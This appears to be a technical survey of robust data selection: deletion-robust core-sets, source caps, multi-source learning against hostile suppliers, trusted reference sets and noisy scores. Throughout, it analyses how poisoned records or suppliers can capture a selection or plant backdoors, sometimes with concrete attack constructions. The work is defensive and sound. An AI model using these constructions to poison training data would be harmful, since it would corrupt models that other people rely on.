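The core-set consists of the records set aside, the drawn records, and the backups. After the deletion, the owner tries a range of gain levels. At each level, the owner starts a subset with the surviving records drawn at that level or above, then adds stored records whose gain still reaches the level, up to a total of k. The owner then keeps the best of these subsets.

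The gains in a pool must be nearly equal because the adversary can choose which records to delete. Suppose a pool of 2,500 held 250 records with a gain of 10 and 2,250 with a gain of 1. A random draw would gain 1.9 on average. Deleting the 250 best records would reduce that average by 1.0, more than half, even though the drawn record had only a one-in-ten chance of being deleted. If the gains differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε, the drawn records lose at most about 2ε of their value on average.

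The approximation factor is (1 − 3ε)/2, which is close to one half. The half comes from the gain level OPT/(2k), where OPT is the value of the best surviving subset. If the rebuilding step finds k records that each add at least this much, they are worth at least OPT/2. If it finds fewer, each record of the best subset that it left out would add less than OPT/(2k). Together they would add less than OPT/2, so the records it found must be worth at least OPT/2. The 3ε accounts for the deleted draws and the gaps between levels.

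The core-set holds on the order of k + (d log k)/ε² records. That is much less than dk for large budgets, but the constants can still make it large. With k = 1,350, d = 250 and ε = 0.1, there are 84 gain levels with up to 2,500 backups each. In the worst case, the core-set holds about 210,000 of the pool's 270,000 records, for an approximation factor of 0.35.

### Smaller pools for later picks

*Coresets remembered and items forgotten* (Zhang, Tatti and Gionis, 2022) drops the gain levels. Its algorithm draws each record with probability inversely proportional to its marginal gain. A record with ten times the gain is one-tenth as likely to be drawn, so deleting any one record lowers the expected gain by the same amount. In the mixed pool of 2,500, the 250 most damaging deletions remove only 10% of the expected gain, instead of more than half.

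The algorithm also shrinks the pools as selection goes on. At step j, it stores the d/(jε) records with the highest gains and draws one of them. The gains of successive draws never rise, so the j-th draw accounts for at most 1/j of the value so far. Using a pool 1/j the size makes the drawn record j times as likely to be removed, but its smaller share of the value keeps the expected loss from growing.

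The core-set then holds at most d + k + d(ln k + 1)/ε records, and the factor is (1 − 2ε)/2. With k = 1,350, d = 250 and the same factor of 0.35, the limit is about 15,300 records, under 6% of the pool. PRo's fixed subset would need about 1.5 million records, although its guarantee holds even if the adversary sees the subset.

This version needs repeated access to the pool. For a stream, Zhang and colleagues put a buffer of d/ε records in front of a standard one-pass algorithm. Whenever the buffer is full, they draw one record from it, again favouring low gains, and pass it to the algorithm. The algorithm adds the record if there is room. Otherwise, it replaces an old record if the new one's gain is at least twice what the old one contributed when it was added. After the deletion, the algorithm processes the surviving records in the buffer in the same way. The core-set has k + d/ε records,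 which matches the lower bound up to a constant. In the example with ε = 0.1, that is 3,850 records, but the factor drops to 0.2.

Even without deletions, no one-pass algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio above one half unless its memory grows with the pool. The streaming versions of these methods that come close to one half therefore have almost the best guarantee possible even without deletions. Methods with repeated access to the pool have more room to improve, because greedy without deletions guarantees a ratio of 0.632.

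### What an adversary can do after seeing the draws

All the guarantees for random draws assume that D does not depend on those draws. The adversary may know the algorithm and have unlimited computing power, but must in effect choose the deletions before the algorithm runs.

An example with a pool of 100 clusters tests this assumption. Each cluster has 2,000 identical records, and f counts the clusters that a subset covers. Let k = 100, d = 99 and ε = 0.1. The algorithm of Kazemi and colleagues draws one record from every cluster. No remaining record would then increase f, so there are no backups to store. The algorithm has also set aside the 100 records with the highest individual values. If the records in one cluster are worth very slightly more than the rest, all 100 come from that cluster.

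With 99 deletions, an adversary who doesn't know which records were drawn has about a one-in-twenty chance of deleting at least one of them. An adversary who has seen the draws can use the same 99 deletions to remove the drawn record from all but one of the 100 clusters. The core-set then covers only that cluster, although the surviving pool still has plenty of records from all 100.

Poison planted before selection fits the assumption. Suppose the pool contains at most d poisoned records, fixed in advance, and an audit finds every one that reached the core-set. Removing these leaves the same core-set records as deleting all the poison from the pool, so the guarantee holds even though the auditor checked only the core-set. The guarantee no longer holds if the owner publishes the selection, or pays suppliers for the records used, and a supplier responds by withdrawing exactly the records that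 were selected.

The audit is still necessary because the algorithm sets aside all of a supplier's 250 poisoned records for the core-set if they have the highest individual values in the pool.

Mitrović, Bogunovic and colleagues (2017), in *Streaming Robust Submodular Maximization*, let the adversary inspect the core-set before deleting records. Their algorithm, STAR-T, reads the stream once and makes no random draws. It sorts records into partitions of buckets like PRo's, with up to 2ⁱ records per bucket in partition i. Each record goes into the first bucket that has room and where its marginal gain is at least T/2ⁱ. The threshold T is a fixed fraction of the best value achievable after the deletion, and the algorithm has to guess that value. Small buckets therefore collect a few very valuable records, and large ones collect many records of lower value.

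The proof has two cases. In the first, at least half of the buckets in some partition are full. Each full bucket is worth at least T, and there are too many of them for the adversary to remove a large share of every one. Otherwise, the last partition has a bucket that isn't full, and any record that STAR-T discarded would have added less than T/k to it. Even k discarded records would have added less than T in total, so the stored records must account for most of the value.

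As k grows, the factor approaches 0.149. The store must be large enough that the draws need not be hidden. With k = 1,350 and d = 250, the theorem requires room for about 157,000 records. STAR-T needs a separate store for each guess of the best value, so two guesses would take more room than the pool. The highest factor that Zhang and colleagues list for an adversary who sees the store is 0.514, from 2020 work by Feldman and others, with a core-set on the order of dk.

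### Records with different costs, and quotas

Some records use more of the budget than others, because long documents take up more of a training run than short ones and some data carries a licence fee. A knapsack constraint gives every record a weight and limits the total to K, scaled so that no record's weight is less than 1. *Adversarially Robust Submodular Maximization under Knapsack Constraints* (Avdiukhin, Mitrović and colleagues, 2019) adapts STAR-T to this constraint by comparing each record's gain per unit of weight with the threshold.

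Now d deletions can remove records with a total cost of up to dK, and preparing for that in advance would make the store about K times larger. The algorithm instead opens new buckets only when expensive records fill up the existing ones, which keeps the number of stored records near K + d, apart from logarithmic factors. The approximation factor is constant with one cost limit and on the order of 1/q with q separate limits, even when the deletions depend on the core-set.

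Quotas, such as at most one film per genre or a cap on each source, are matroid constraints. A matroid is a family of permitted subsets in which every part of a permitted subset is also permitted, and a smaller permitted subset can always gain some record from a larger one and remain permitted. Here k is the size of the largest permitted subset. Any record can replace any other under a plain budget, but a replacement must also satisfy any quotas, so a good backup may be unusable.

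Dütting and colleagues keep the random pools and reach a factor of about 0.279, or 1/3.582. The proof divides the value of the best surviving subset into three parts. The first is at most the value of the drawn records. The second comes from records excluded by the quotas and has the same bound, because each can be matched to a different drawn record whose gain is at least nearly as large. The third comes from records in the store, and the best known algorithm for matroids recovers it to within a factor of 1.582. Ignoring terms that shrink with ε, these bounds add up to 3.582. In a stream, records do not arrive in order of gain, so the algorithm must sometimes replace earlier choices, which raises the sum to 5.582.

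*Deletion Robust Non-Monotone Submodular Maximization over Matroids* extends this to scores that can fall when records are added. Its method keeps a small core-set, which no earlier method did for such scores under any type of constraint.

In the table, ε is an accuracy setting, and sizes omit constant factors.

| Method | Limit on the subset | Core-set size | Approximation factor | Passes over the pool | May deletions depend on the core-set? |
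|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzasoleiman and colleagues | k records | (dk log k)/ε | 1/2 − ε | One | Yes |
| Mitrović and colleagues (STAR-T) | k records | (k + d log k) log² k | Near 0.149 for large k | One | Yes |
| Kazemi and colleagues | k records | k + (d log k)/ε² | 1/2 − ε | Several | No |
| Kazemi and colleagues, streaming | k records | (k log k)/ε + (d log² k)/ε³ | 1/2 − ε | One | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | k records | k + (d log k)/ε | 1/2 − ε | Several | No |
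| Zhang and colleagues, streaming | k records, or one matroid | k + d/ε | 1/4 − ε/2 | One | No |
| Dütting and colleagues | One matroid | k + (d/ε²) log(k/ε) | Near 0.279 | Several | No |
| Dütting and colleagues, streaming | One matroid | k + (d/ε²) log(k/ε) | Near 0.179 | One | No |
| Avdiukhin and colleagues | Total cost K | K + d, times logarithmic factors | Constant | One | Yes |

### Core-sets in experiments

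In practice, much smaller core-sets have been enough. Dütting and colleagues tested their method on films, a social network and two sets of map locations, with an adversary who deleted a high-value set of records. The core-sets averaged about 2d records, and the version with repeated access to the pool typically kept at least 90 to 95% of the value greedy reached knowing the deletions in advance. To make the core-sets this small, they set ε to 0.99, where their proof guarantees only about one part in 60,000 of the best value. The result is therefore evidence about these datasets and this adversary, with little support from the theorem.

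The experiments by Zhang and colleagues have the same limitation. They used five datasets with between 22,046 and 137,543 items, deleted 100 items from each, and set ε to 0.5, where the guarantee for their streaming method is zero. Their method with repeated access did best overall and was also the most robust when an adversary chose deletions from the core-set itself, a case its theorem does not cover. The uniform draws of Dütting and colleagues usually did worst at the core-set sizes tested. The chain of copies preserved value well but became very slow as d grew.

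STAR-T also did better than its bound suggests. Mitrović and colleagues built one core-set of films and then kept only the dramas, which removed 59% of the collection. The rebuilt selection came within several percent of the value greedy selection reached on the remaining films. Core-sets can be large. Under two knapsack constraints, Avdiukhin and colleagues stored about 5% of the accounts in a Twitter network, but 2,745 of the roughly 4,000 in a Facebook network.

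Few of these studies trained a model afterwards. Kazemi and colleagues did, but they selected features instead of records. Their goal was to choose five of 113 yes-or-no features for predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, after deleting ten sensitive ones, such as those for race and sex. A classifier trained on five features from the surviving core-set was 79.1% accurate, compared with 79.3% for greedy selection given the deletions in advance. The core-set had held 22 features. The chain of copies had held 39 and led to an accuracy of 78.8%.

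Their largest test split 2,458,285 census records at random among 12 machines. Each machine protected against 25 deletions and stored about 350 records, for a final subset of at most 100. They then deleted 50% or 80% of the data at random, all the men, or all the women. In every case, the rebuilt subset scored higher than one from a standard distributed method that knew the deletions in advance. The published version, *Scalable Deletion-Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018), describes the method as robust even to the deletion of 80% of the data. But random deletion is a mild test, because losing 80% at random still leaves more than 800 stored records across the 12 machines from which to choose 100.

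Deleting all the men or all the women is closer to what happens when a supplier withdraws, but the guarantees are not useful for removals of realistic size. If one supplier contributed a tenth of the 270,000 instructions, d would be 27,000. For a factor of 0.35, Zhang and colleagues' upper bound on the size of the core-set would then be about 1.5 million records, more than five times the size of the pool.

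## Protecting against whole sources rather than single records

A deletion budget is measured in records, but owners usually learn that a supplier is hostile rather than a particular record. They then have to drop everything that supplier sent, which can be the entire selection.

Suppose honest suppliers send groups of at most ten near-identical records, and one hostile supplier sends 100 groups of eleven identical records, each group unlike anything else in the pool. Under facility location, the first record chosen from a hostile group adds 11 to the objective, while an honest record adds at most 10. Greedy with k = 100 therefore takes all its records from the hostile supplier, whose 1,100 records are only 0.4% of a pool of 270,000. To plan for losing all 100 selected records, the owner would have to set τ = 100. Every subset of 100 records would then have a robust value of 0, so the robust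 objective could not be used to choose between them.

A selection spread over many suppliers could survive the loss of any one of them. The removal problem doesn't account for this because its adversary may remove any τ records, regardless of supplier. Two changes to the problem take suppliers into account, though both are derived from the definitions rather than from published theorems about poisoned suppliers.

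### Choosing sources instead of records

The first repair treats each source as one element, which the owner takes whole or leaves. Let U(T) be all the records of the sources in a set T, and let g(T) = f(U(T)). (The letter g no longer stands for the robust value.) If f is monotone and submodular, so is g:

- If T ⊆ T′, then U(T) ⊆ U(T′), so g(T) ≤ g(T′).
- g(A) + g(B) ≥ f(U(A) ∪ U(B)) + f(U(A) ∩ U(B)) ≥ g(A ∪ B) + g(A ∩ B).

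The first inequality in the second line follows from the submodularity of f. The second follows from monotonicity, because U(A) ∪ U(B) equals U(A ∪ B) and U(A) ∩ U(B) contains every record in U(A ∩ B).

The results for records therefore carry over, with k as the number of sources taken and τ as the number b of bad ones. PRo's theorem would need thousands of sources, but with a few dozen the owner can often find the best choice exactly. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 sources out of 20, and to find the one that best withstands the loss of any two, the owner only has to compute g for the 125,970 possible sets of eight remaining sources.

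Data buyers already choose whole sources. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes work by Rekatsinas and others in which the coverage of a set of sources is monotone and submodular, so greedy selection has a guarantee. *SourceSplice* (2025) instead values a set of sources by the performance of a model trained on their combined data. The derivation helps there only if that measure is submodular for single records. If sources differ in size, the budget becomes a knapsack constraint with each source's record count as its weight, the setting that Avdiukhin and colleagues studied.

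The drawback is that the owner can no longer select within a source. If 20 suppliers contribute equally to the pool of 270,000 instructions, each provides 13,500 records, ten times the 1,350 on which Zhao and colleagues trained.

### A cap on each source

The second repair still selects individual records but takes at most c from any source, a constraint called a partition matroid. The b bad sources can then contribute at most bc of the selected records, however many they submit. If k = 100 records are selected from 20 sources with a cap of 5, and two of the sources are bad, then τ = 2 × 5 = 10.

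For τ = 10 and η = 1, PRo's buckets take up 10 + 10 + 12 + 16 + 16 = 64 records, which leaves 36 for the main part. One bad source would need a robust part of 27 records, three would need 79, and four would need 148, which is more than the whole budget. The theorem by Bogunovic and colleagues does not guarantee robustness here, because it assumes no caps and does not cover a budget this small.

*Resilient Non-Submodular Maximization over Matroid Constraints* does cover caps and removals together. It uses the bait method of Tzoumas and colleagues, keeping the selection within the caps. The factor is at least

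max(1 − κ, 1/(τ + 1)) / (1 + κ)

where κ is the curvature of f. (The printed theorem has the size of the selection in place of τ in one term, but its own special case without removals requires τ.) With κ = 1 and τ = 10, this is only about 0.045.

Even when nobody removes anything, caps lower greedy's guarantee to a factor of 1/(1 + κ), which is one half at worst. For example, suppose the cap is 1, one source holds two unrelated and equally valuable records, x and y, and another holds only a copy of x. If greedy takes x first, the cap rules out y and the copy adds nothing. The best choice, y and the copy, is worth twice as much.

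Guarding against any ten removals is also more than the owner needs. There are about 17 trillion ways to remove ten records from 100, but only 190 ways to pick two bad sources from 20. The owner can check all 190 to compute exactly how much value a selection would keep in the worst case. SATURATE becomes practical because it averages 190 objectives instead of trillions. It doesn't need caps, although its guarantee still requires a subset larger than k.

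A cap limits how many records a bad source can place, but as few as ten records could still account for most of f. The cap also limits poison that nobody ever finds. If the owner chooses 1,350 records from 20 sources with a cap of 68, one hostile supplier can place at most 68. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor, though the threshold for fine-tuning may be different. A supplier who registers under five names can place five times as many records.

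Caps do the most harm when an honest source holds rare data. Suppose f counts the medical conditions that a selection covers. Nineteen general hospitals have records of the same 40 common conditions, and one specialist hospital has records of 30 rare conditions that appear nowhere else. Without caps, 100 records can cover all 70 conditions. With a cap of 5 records per source, they cover at most 45, and 55 of the 95 records from the general hospitals add nothing. Raising every cap to 30 would allow the selection to cover all the rare conditions again, but two bad sources could then supply 60 of the 100 records.

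The owner could raise the cap for the specialist alone, but cannot justify this using f. The specialist's records score well because no other source has anything like them, and the hostile supplier's 100 unusual groups scored well for the same reason.

The caps should apply to one joint selection across all sources, whether or not there is an adversary. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Multi-Source Data Selection via Learnable Categorical Priors* that selecting from each source separately leads to redundant choices. In *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching*, Agrawal, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) cap the number of records from each subject domain in a fine-tuning batch to improve coverage. They choose the records with a single score that favors those that do not repeat what other domains supplied.

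### Why corrupted sources are easier to overcome than corrupted records

Caps limit the damage from hostile sources but don't identify them. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) asked in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* whether a learner can do better and come arbitrarily close to the best available model despite these sources.

Kearns and Li showed in 1993 that if an algorithm learns from a single dataset and an adversary corrupts each record with probability p, the algorithm cannot guarantee an error below p/(1 − p), even with unlimited data. With p = 10%, this limit is about 11%.

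More data does not help. Suppose a pool of 100,000 records has 90,000 honest ones, including 5,000 about a rare kind of case whose true label is "yes". The adversary's 10,000 records include 5,000 about the same kind of case, labelled "no". If the true label were "no", the adversary would write "yes", and the merged pool would look the same, so the learner can only guess which label is true. A pool ten times larger would have ten times as many of both labels, and the learner would still have to guess.

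Now suppose the same records come from 20 sources with 5,000 records each, and two of the sources are hostile. Each honest source has about 278 rare cases, all labelled "yes". The 5,000 false labels have to come from the two hostile sources and make up half their records, so those sources stand out from the other 18. To avoid standing out, the hostile sources would have to send data so similar to the honest data that it would do little harm.

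The learner has to use information about which records came from the same source. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that a learner that merges all the data before training fails even against an adversary confined to a fixed set of sources. For some distribution of data, its error exceeds s/(8(1 − s)) with a probability of more than 1/20, where s is the share of hostile sources. When s = 10%, this bound is about 1.4%, and it does not shrink as each source supplies more records.

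Their positive result rests on four assumptions:

- The honest sources all draw their records independently from the same distribution.
- Every source supplies the same number of records, m.
- Fewer than half of the N sources are hostile.
- As the data grow, the measured error approaches the true error for all models in the chosen class at once. Statisticians call this uniform convergence.

The adversary may know the algorithm and the true distribution, and may see all the data before replacing the hostile sources' records with anything. A stronger adversary also chooses which sources to corrupt after seeing the data.

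The algorithm compares sources by their discrepancy, which is the largest difference, over all models in the class, between a model's average error on one source and its average error on the other.

1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of sources.
2. Keep each source whose discrepancy from at least half of the others is below a threshold. The threshold is the largest difference that chance would plausibly produce between two honest sources.
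3. Train on all the records from the sources kept.

Honest sources are in the majority and close to one another, so with high probability the algorithm keeps them all. It may also keep hostile sources, but only those close to at least one honest source, so any model's error on each of them is close to the model's true error. The algorithm does not need to know how many sources are hostile.

For typical model classes, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the error exceeds that of the best model by at most about

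1/√((N − b)m) + (b/N)/√m

The first term is what a learner would get from the honest data alone, and the second is what the attack adds. Both approach zero as m grows. With 20 sources of 10,000 records each, two of them hostile, the sum is about 0.0034, compared with 0.01 for training on a single honest source. An honest participant therefore gains from pooling data even when some others are malicious. If the adversary picks its sources after seeing the data, the factor b/N is replaced by its fourth root and the sum rises to about 0.008. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that this weaker result comes from their proof technique.

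They also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, some distribution and adversary make the error exceed (b/N)/(8m) with probability greater than 1/20. The proof uses a case so rare that only a few honest sources contain it. The hostile sources copy those sources but flip the label on the rare case, so equal numbers of sources give each label. If the share of hostile sources stays the same, adding more sources does not lower this bound, so each source has to supply more records.

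The owner should compare and filter sources before selecting records, using everything each source sent. After selection with a cap of 5, only five records from each source would remain to compare, and chance differences on the order of 1/√5, or about 0.45, would hide almost any attack.

The guarantee applies to training on all the records kept, so selecting only some of them can also undo it. If five of a supplier's 5,000 records are poisoned, they change any model's average error on that source by at most 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1), so the source easily passes the filter. But if those five score well in selection, they can fill the source's whole quota. A cap is still useful after the filter because it limits how many poisoned records one supplier can place.

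### Comparing sources with a trusted sample

The filter needs an honest majority. An owner with a small trusted dataset can do without one by comparing each source with that dataset instead of with the other sources. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, use this comparison to give each source a weight in training. If dᵢ is the discrepancy between source i and the trusted sample, and mᵢ is the number of records from source i, they choose non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

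Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted sample. The second favours spreading the weight over many records, which reduces random error. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the owner chooses it by cross-validation on the trusted sample.

For example, two sources of 100 records each might have discrepancies of 0.05 and 0.4. With λ = 1, the second source gets no weight. With λ = 5, it gets about 21%, and as λ grows further its weight approaches one half, as if the owner had merged the data.

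In one test, a classifier learned to tell positive from negative reviews of a product, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of 956 others. Averaged over all 957 products, the method's error was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% using the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% using all the reviews merged. Nobody had tampered with the reviews, so this tested how the method handles less relevant data rather than poisoned data.

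In a second test, Konstantinov and Lampert split animal images into a trusted group of 500 images and 59 sources of the same size, then deliberately corrupted some of the sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, weighting did significantly better than merging in 468 of 510 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Taking the median of models trained on separate sources worked reasonably well only while fewer than half were corrupted. None of the six corruptions was designed to evade the weighting, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would work against a supplier who knows the method.

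*FLEA* (2021) takes up learning from several unreliable sources when the model must also be fair.

### When honest sources differ from one another

Real suppliers rarely draw from the same distribution. The specialist hospital in the earlier example would have a high discrepancy from the general hospitals, so the majority filter might reject it. Weighting would also reduce its influence unless the trusted sample included enough rare conditions. A looser threshold would keep the specialist but also let hostile sources deviate further without being rejected.

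No algorithm can avoid this conflict entirely. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) considers honest sources that see different kinds of cases but agree on the correct labels. Suppose only two hospitals have data on a certain condition, they label it differently, and one of them is lying. Even with unlimited records from both, the learner would have only a 50% chance of picking the honest one, so it can't guarantee a single model that is accurate for every honest source.

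Training a separate model for each source remains possible, though this does not help an owner who wants one model for everyone. The honest hospital gets a model that fits its own labels, and it does not matter what the other one gets. Qiao gives an algorithm for this whose total data requirement grows with the number of hostile sources plus the logarithm of the total number of sources, rather than with the total number of sources. But the algorithm searches through possible sets of honest sources, which takes exponential time, and Qiao conjectures that no fast algorithm can achieve a comparable reduction.

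Less extreme differences between honest sources still reduce the number of bad sources that a learner can tolerate. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) studies training in which each source reports a gradient, the direction in which its data would move the model. It assumes that the average squared distance between the honest sources' gradients and their mean is at most G² plus B² times the squared length of that mean. Under this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless the share s of hostile sources is below 1/(2 + B²), instead of the usual one half. The reason, according to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), is that a hostile source can be indistinguishable from an honest one with unusual data.

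Below that limit, the smallest error that any algorithm can guarantee is still at least proportional to

G² s / (1 − (2 + B²)s)

Collecting more records from each source does not remove this error if the sources really differ. With B² = 2, the multiplier on G² is about 0.17 when a tenth of the sources are hostile, and 1 when a fifth are. In the example with 20 sources, going from two hostile sources to four would therefore make the unavoidable error six times as large. Allouah and colleagues show that no guarantee is possible once a quarter of the sources are hostile, which is five in this example.

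## When poison distorts the scores by which records are chosen

Because facility location sums over the whole pool, anyone who adds records to the pool can shift the selection without touching anyone else's data.

In the six-record pool (three a records, two b records and one c) with k = 2, a supplier can distort the scores by adding four identical records that resemble nothing else. Greedy then takes one of the four instead of a b record. The new pair has a value of 7 over all ten records, the highest any pair can reach, but its value on the six honest records is 3, compared with 5 for the original pair.

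The supplier's records can do damage even if greedy never selects them. If the supplier adds two copies of c instead, c's group has value 3 and overtakes the b records. Greedy then takes an a record and a record from c's group. If that second record is c itself, an audit of the selection would find no poison to delete, but the selection's value on the honest records has dropped from 5 to 4.

The possible damage depends on how much of the pool k records can cover. If no similarity exceeds 1, the injected records contribute at most pn to any subset's value, where p is the poison rate and n is the size of the pool. Greedy's subset is therefore worth at least

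0.632 × (the best value on the honest records) − pn

on the honest records. If the best subset covers half of a pool of 270,000, poisoning 1% of the pool lowers this guarantee only from about 85,300 to 82,600. But if the honest records come in groups of ten, as in the earlier example with a hostile supplier, the best 100 cover only 1,000 records. The supplier's 1,100 records were then enough to take over the whole selection. Pools with many small groups are the most exposed.

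### Measuring coverage on trusted records

The owner can remove this effect by summing over a trusted reference set T instead of the pool:

f_T(S) = Σ max { sim(a, u) : a ∈ S }, summed over every record u in T

The candidates still come from the pool. The score is still monotone and submodular, because the argument for facility location applies to each term separately. Injected records no longer add terms, so they cannot change the value of any honest subset. If T consists of the six honest records, the four identical injected records have value 0, and greedy again selects a pair worth 5. Deleting poison from the pool later doesn't change f_T either. With 1,000 reference records, evaluating one candidate takes 1,000 comparisons instead of 270,000.

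The main difficulty is collecting enough records that someone can vouch for. A group missing from T has no weight in the scores. A random sample of 1,000 honest records has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 0.1% of the honest data. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 records.

The reference set must also be large enough to compare subsets reliably. About 740 reference records are enough to estimate the average coverage of a single subset, fixed in advance, to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But greedy searches through many subsets and may find one that happens to suit T. With 270,000 candidates, a standard bound that covers every possible subset at once requires about 23,000 reference records for k = 10 and 179,000 for k = 100. These are worst-case sizes, and an owner with fewer records can keep a second trusted sample of about 740 out of the selection and use it to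 check the final subset.

A reference set does not protect against a supplier whose poisoned records resemble the trusted ones. A poisoned record with a similarity of 0.6 to each of the six honest records scores 3.6 on T, so the greedy algorithm still picks it first. A supplier who has seen T can imitate it, which is a reason to keep T private.

### When the reported values are wrong

In the examples so far, the distorted score is still submodular. It just measures the wrong thing. Other errors destroy submodularity itself, for instance when a subset's value comes from a learned model or from a party that may lie. Horel and Singer (2024), in *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions*, study what an algorithm can achieve when it sees only a function F that satisfies

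(1 − ε) f(S) ≤ F(S) ≤ (1 + ε) f(S)

for every subset S, where f is submodular. They call F ε-approximately submodular. They assume nothing about the source of the errors, so an adversary may choose them.

Small errors can mislead the greedy algorithm, because it compares the values of whole subsets to find the gain from one record. In a subset of k records, one record may contribute only about 1/k of the value, so an error of that size can hide its contribution completely.

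For example, suppose five records are worth 2 each, many are worth 1, many others are worth almost nothing, and the values simply add up. With k = 100, the best subset is worth 105. Greedy first takes the five best records, for a total of 10. If F now reports 10 instead of 11 for adding a record worth 1, an error of about 9%, greedy takes a nearly worthless record instead. If the same error recurs at every step, greedy ends with about 10 out of 105. Horel and Singer use an example of this kind to show that greedy has no constant factor once errors are much larger than 1/k. (Their printed version distorts only the first such step, after which greedy would recover, but repeating the error stays within the permitted limit.)

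For smaller errors, they prove that greedy reaches at least this fraction of the best reported value:

[1 − ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))²ᵏ (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] / [1 + 4kε/(1 − ε)²]

For k = 100, the formula gives:

| Largest error in a reported value | Greedy's guaranteed factor |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 0.54 |
| 1% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.02 |

When measured by true values, the factor is also multiplied by (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which matters only in the last row. If the owner caps the number of records from each source, a version of the greedy algorithm still has a factor of at least 1/2 − 2kε.

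Switching algorithms does not solve the problem in general. Horel and Singer prove that for errors above about 1/√n, no algorithm can guarantee a constant factor for every budget unless it evaluates exponentially many subsets. For coverage functions, which count the items a subset covers, they prove the same for errors above about 1/∛n.

The proof for coverage functions hides a set H of valuable records in the pool. Every candidate covers the same large group of items, and each record in H also covers one item of its own. Facility location on a reference set can take this form. An algorithm that does not know H will try subsets that contain roughly the average share of H. For each one, the adversary can report the value of an average subset of the same size. The error stays below ε because the shared group makes up almost all of the value of small subsets, and chance differences are relatively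 small in large ones. Since the reported value depends only on the subset's size, the algorithm learns nothing about H and cannot find the subset made up entirely of valuable records.

These lower bounds apply to very large pools and large budgets. With n = 270,000, errors of 4.4% and k of about 57,000, the general bound only caps the factor at 0.42. Even the "exponential" number of evaluations need not be large at that size. For smaller budgets, the guarantee for greedy is more useful.

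An owner can avoid much of this difficulty by computing the scores from similarities instead of accepting reported values. Facility location is submodular even when the similarities are wrong, as long as they are non-negative. If every similarity is within 10% of its true value, the score is too, and greedy selection reaches at least about 0.52 of the best true value (0.632 × 0.9/1.1). The guarantee for k = 100 was only 0.02 when the reported values themselves had errors of 10%.

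The same reasoning favours one fixed reference set over a new sample for each evaluation. A fixed set may be unrepresentative, but the score computed on it is exactly submodular. With new samples, the errors differ from subset to subset. Horel and Singer give a sample size that grows as log n/ε². For errors of 0.1% and n = 270,000, that is on the order of 12 million samples per evaluation, before allowing for how widely the sampled values vary.

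Measuring gains directly also helps. Hassidim and Singer (2016) note in *Submodular Optimization under Noise* that if each pick has at least a share α of the best available gain, the approximation factor is 1 − e^(−α). When every reported gain is within 10% of the truth, α is at least 0.9/1.1, and the factor is about 0.56 for any k. This works only for errors proportional to the gain, because an adversary who can add or subtract a fixed amount can hide every smaller gain.

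### Why averaging works for noise but not for poison

Hassidim and Singer also study random errors. Their main model multiplies each subset's true value by a random factor, drawn independently for each subset. Asking for a subset's value again returns the same answer, so the owner cannot average out the noise.

Greedy selection can fail even here. As the subset grows, the noise in its total value becomes larger than the gain from any one record. Greedy selection then tends to pick the record whose value is most overestimated, and when there are many poor candidates and few good ones, that record is usually poor.

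The remedy is to average over related subsets. The algorithm sets aside a small group of records H. To evaluate a candidate, it adds the candidate and each subset of H in turn to the current selection, then averages the reported values. The errors are independent, so they largely cancel, while a valuable candidate raises most of the values in the average. With suitable versions for different budgets k, the method comes arbitrarily close to the greedy algorithm's usual approximation factor of 0.632 for every k above 2, provided the pool is large enough. For k = 1, no algorithm can guarantee a factor of more than about one half.

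The proof requires far more data than most owners have. For large budgets, k must be at least 3,168 log log n/ε², where ε is now the permitted distance from 0.632. With n = 270,000 and ε = 0.1, this minimum is about 800,000 records, three times the whole pool.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Submodular Optimization under Noise*, use local search, which starts with a full selection of k records and swaps one at a time. It compares averaged values of whole subsets, so it does not have to identify the largest marginal gain, a step that is more sensitive to noise. Their method's approximation factor comes close to 0.632 for k above roughly 1/ε, and evaluations grow only polynomially in 1/ε. They also prove the first constant factor under noise, about 0.316, for general matroid constraints, such as caps on records per source.

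A poisoned record can distort the value of every subset that contains it in the same direction, so averaging over those subsets preserves the error, whereas it would reduce independent noise. Hassidim and Singer give an extreme example in which one record is very valuable and all the others are worth 1. If the errors make every subset containing the valuable record appear to be worth 1, no algorithm can do better than picking at random.

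For large budgets, the method tolerates errors that are related in any way among subsets that differ in up to about √k records, as long as errors are independent between subsets that differ more. A poisoned record can violate this condition by causing related errors in two subsets that have no other record in common. If an adversary can choose all the errors, then even at a small constant error level, no algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor much better than 1/√n without exponentially many evaluations.

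### Planning for the worst change in the similarities

If an attacker distorts the similarities, the owner can plan for the worst distortion within some limit. Lian, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy AI*, do this for a score that rewards coverage and penalises redundancy:

f(S) = Σ max { sim(a, u) : a ∈ S } − (λ/n) Σ sim(a, b)

The first sum runs over every record u in the pool, and the second over all ordered pairs of different records a and b in S. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Like the penalised score that Zhao and colleagues use, this score is submodular but not monotone.

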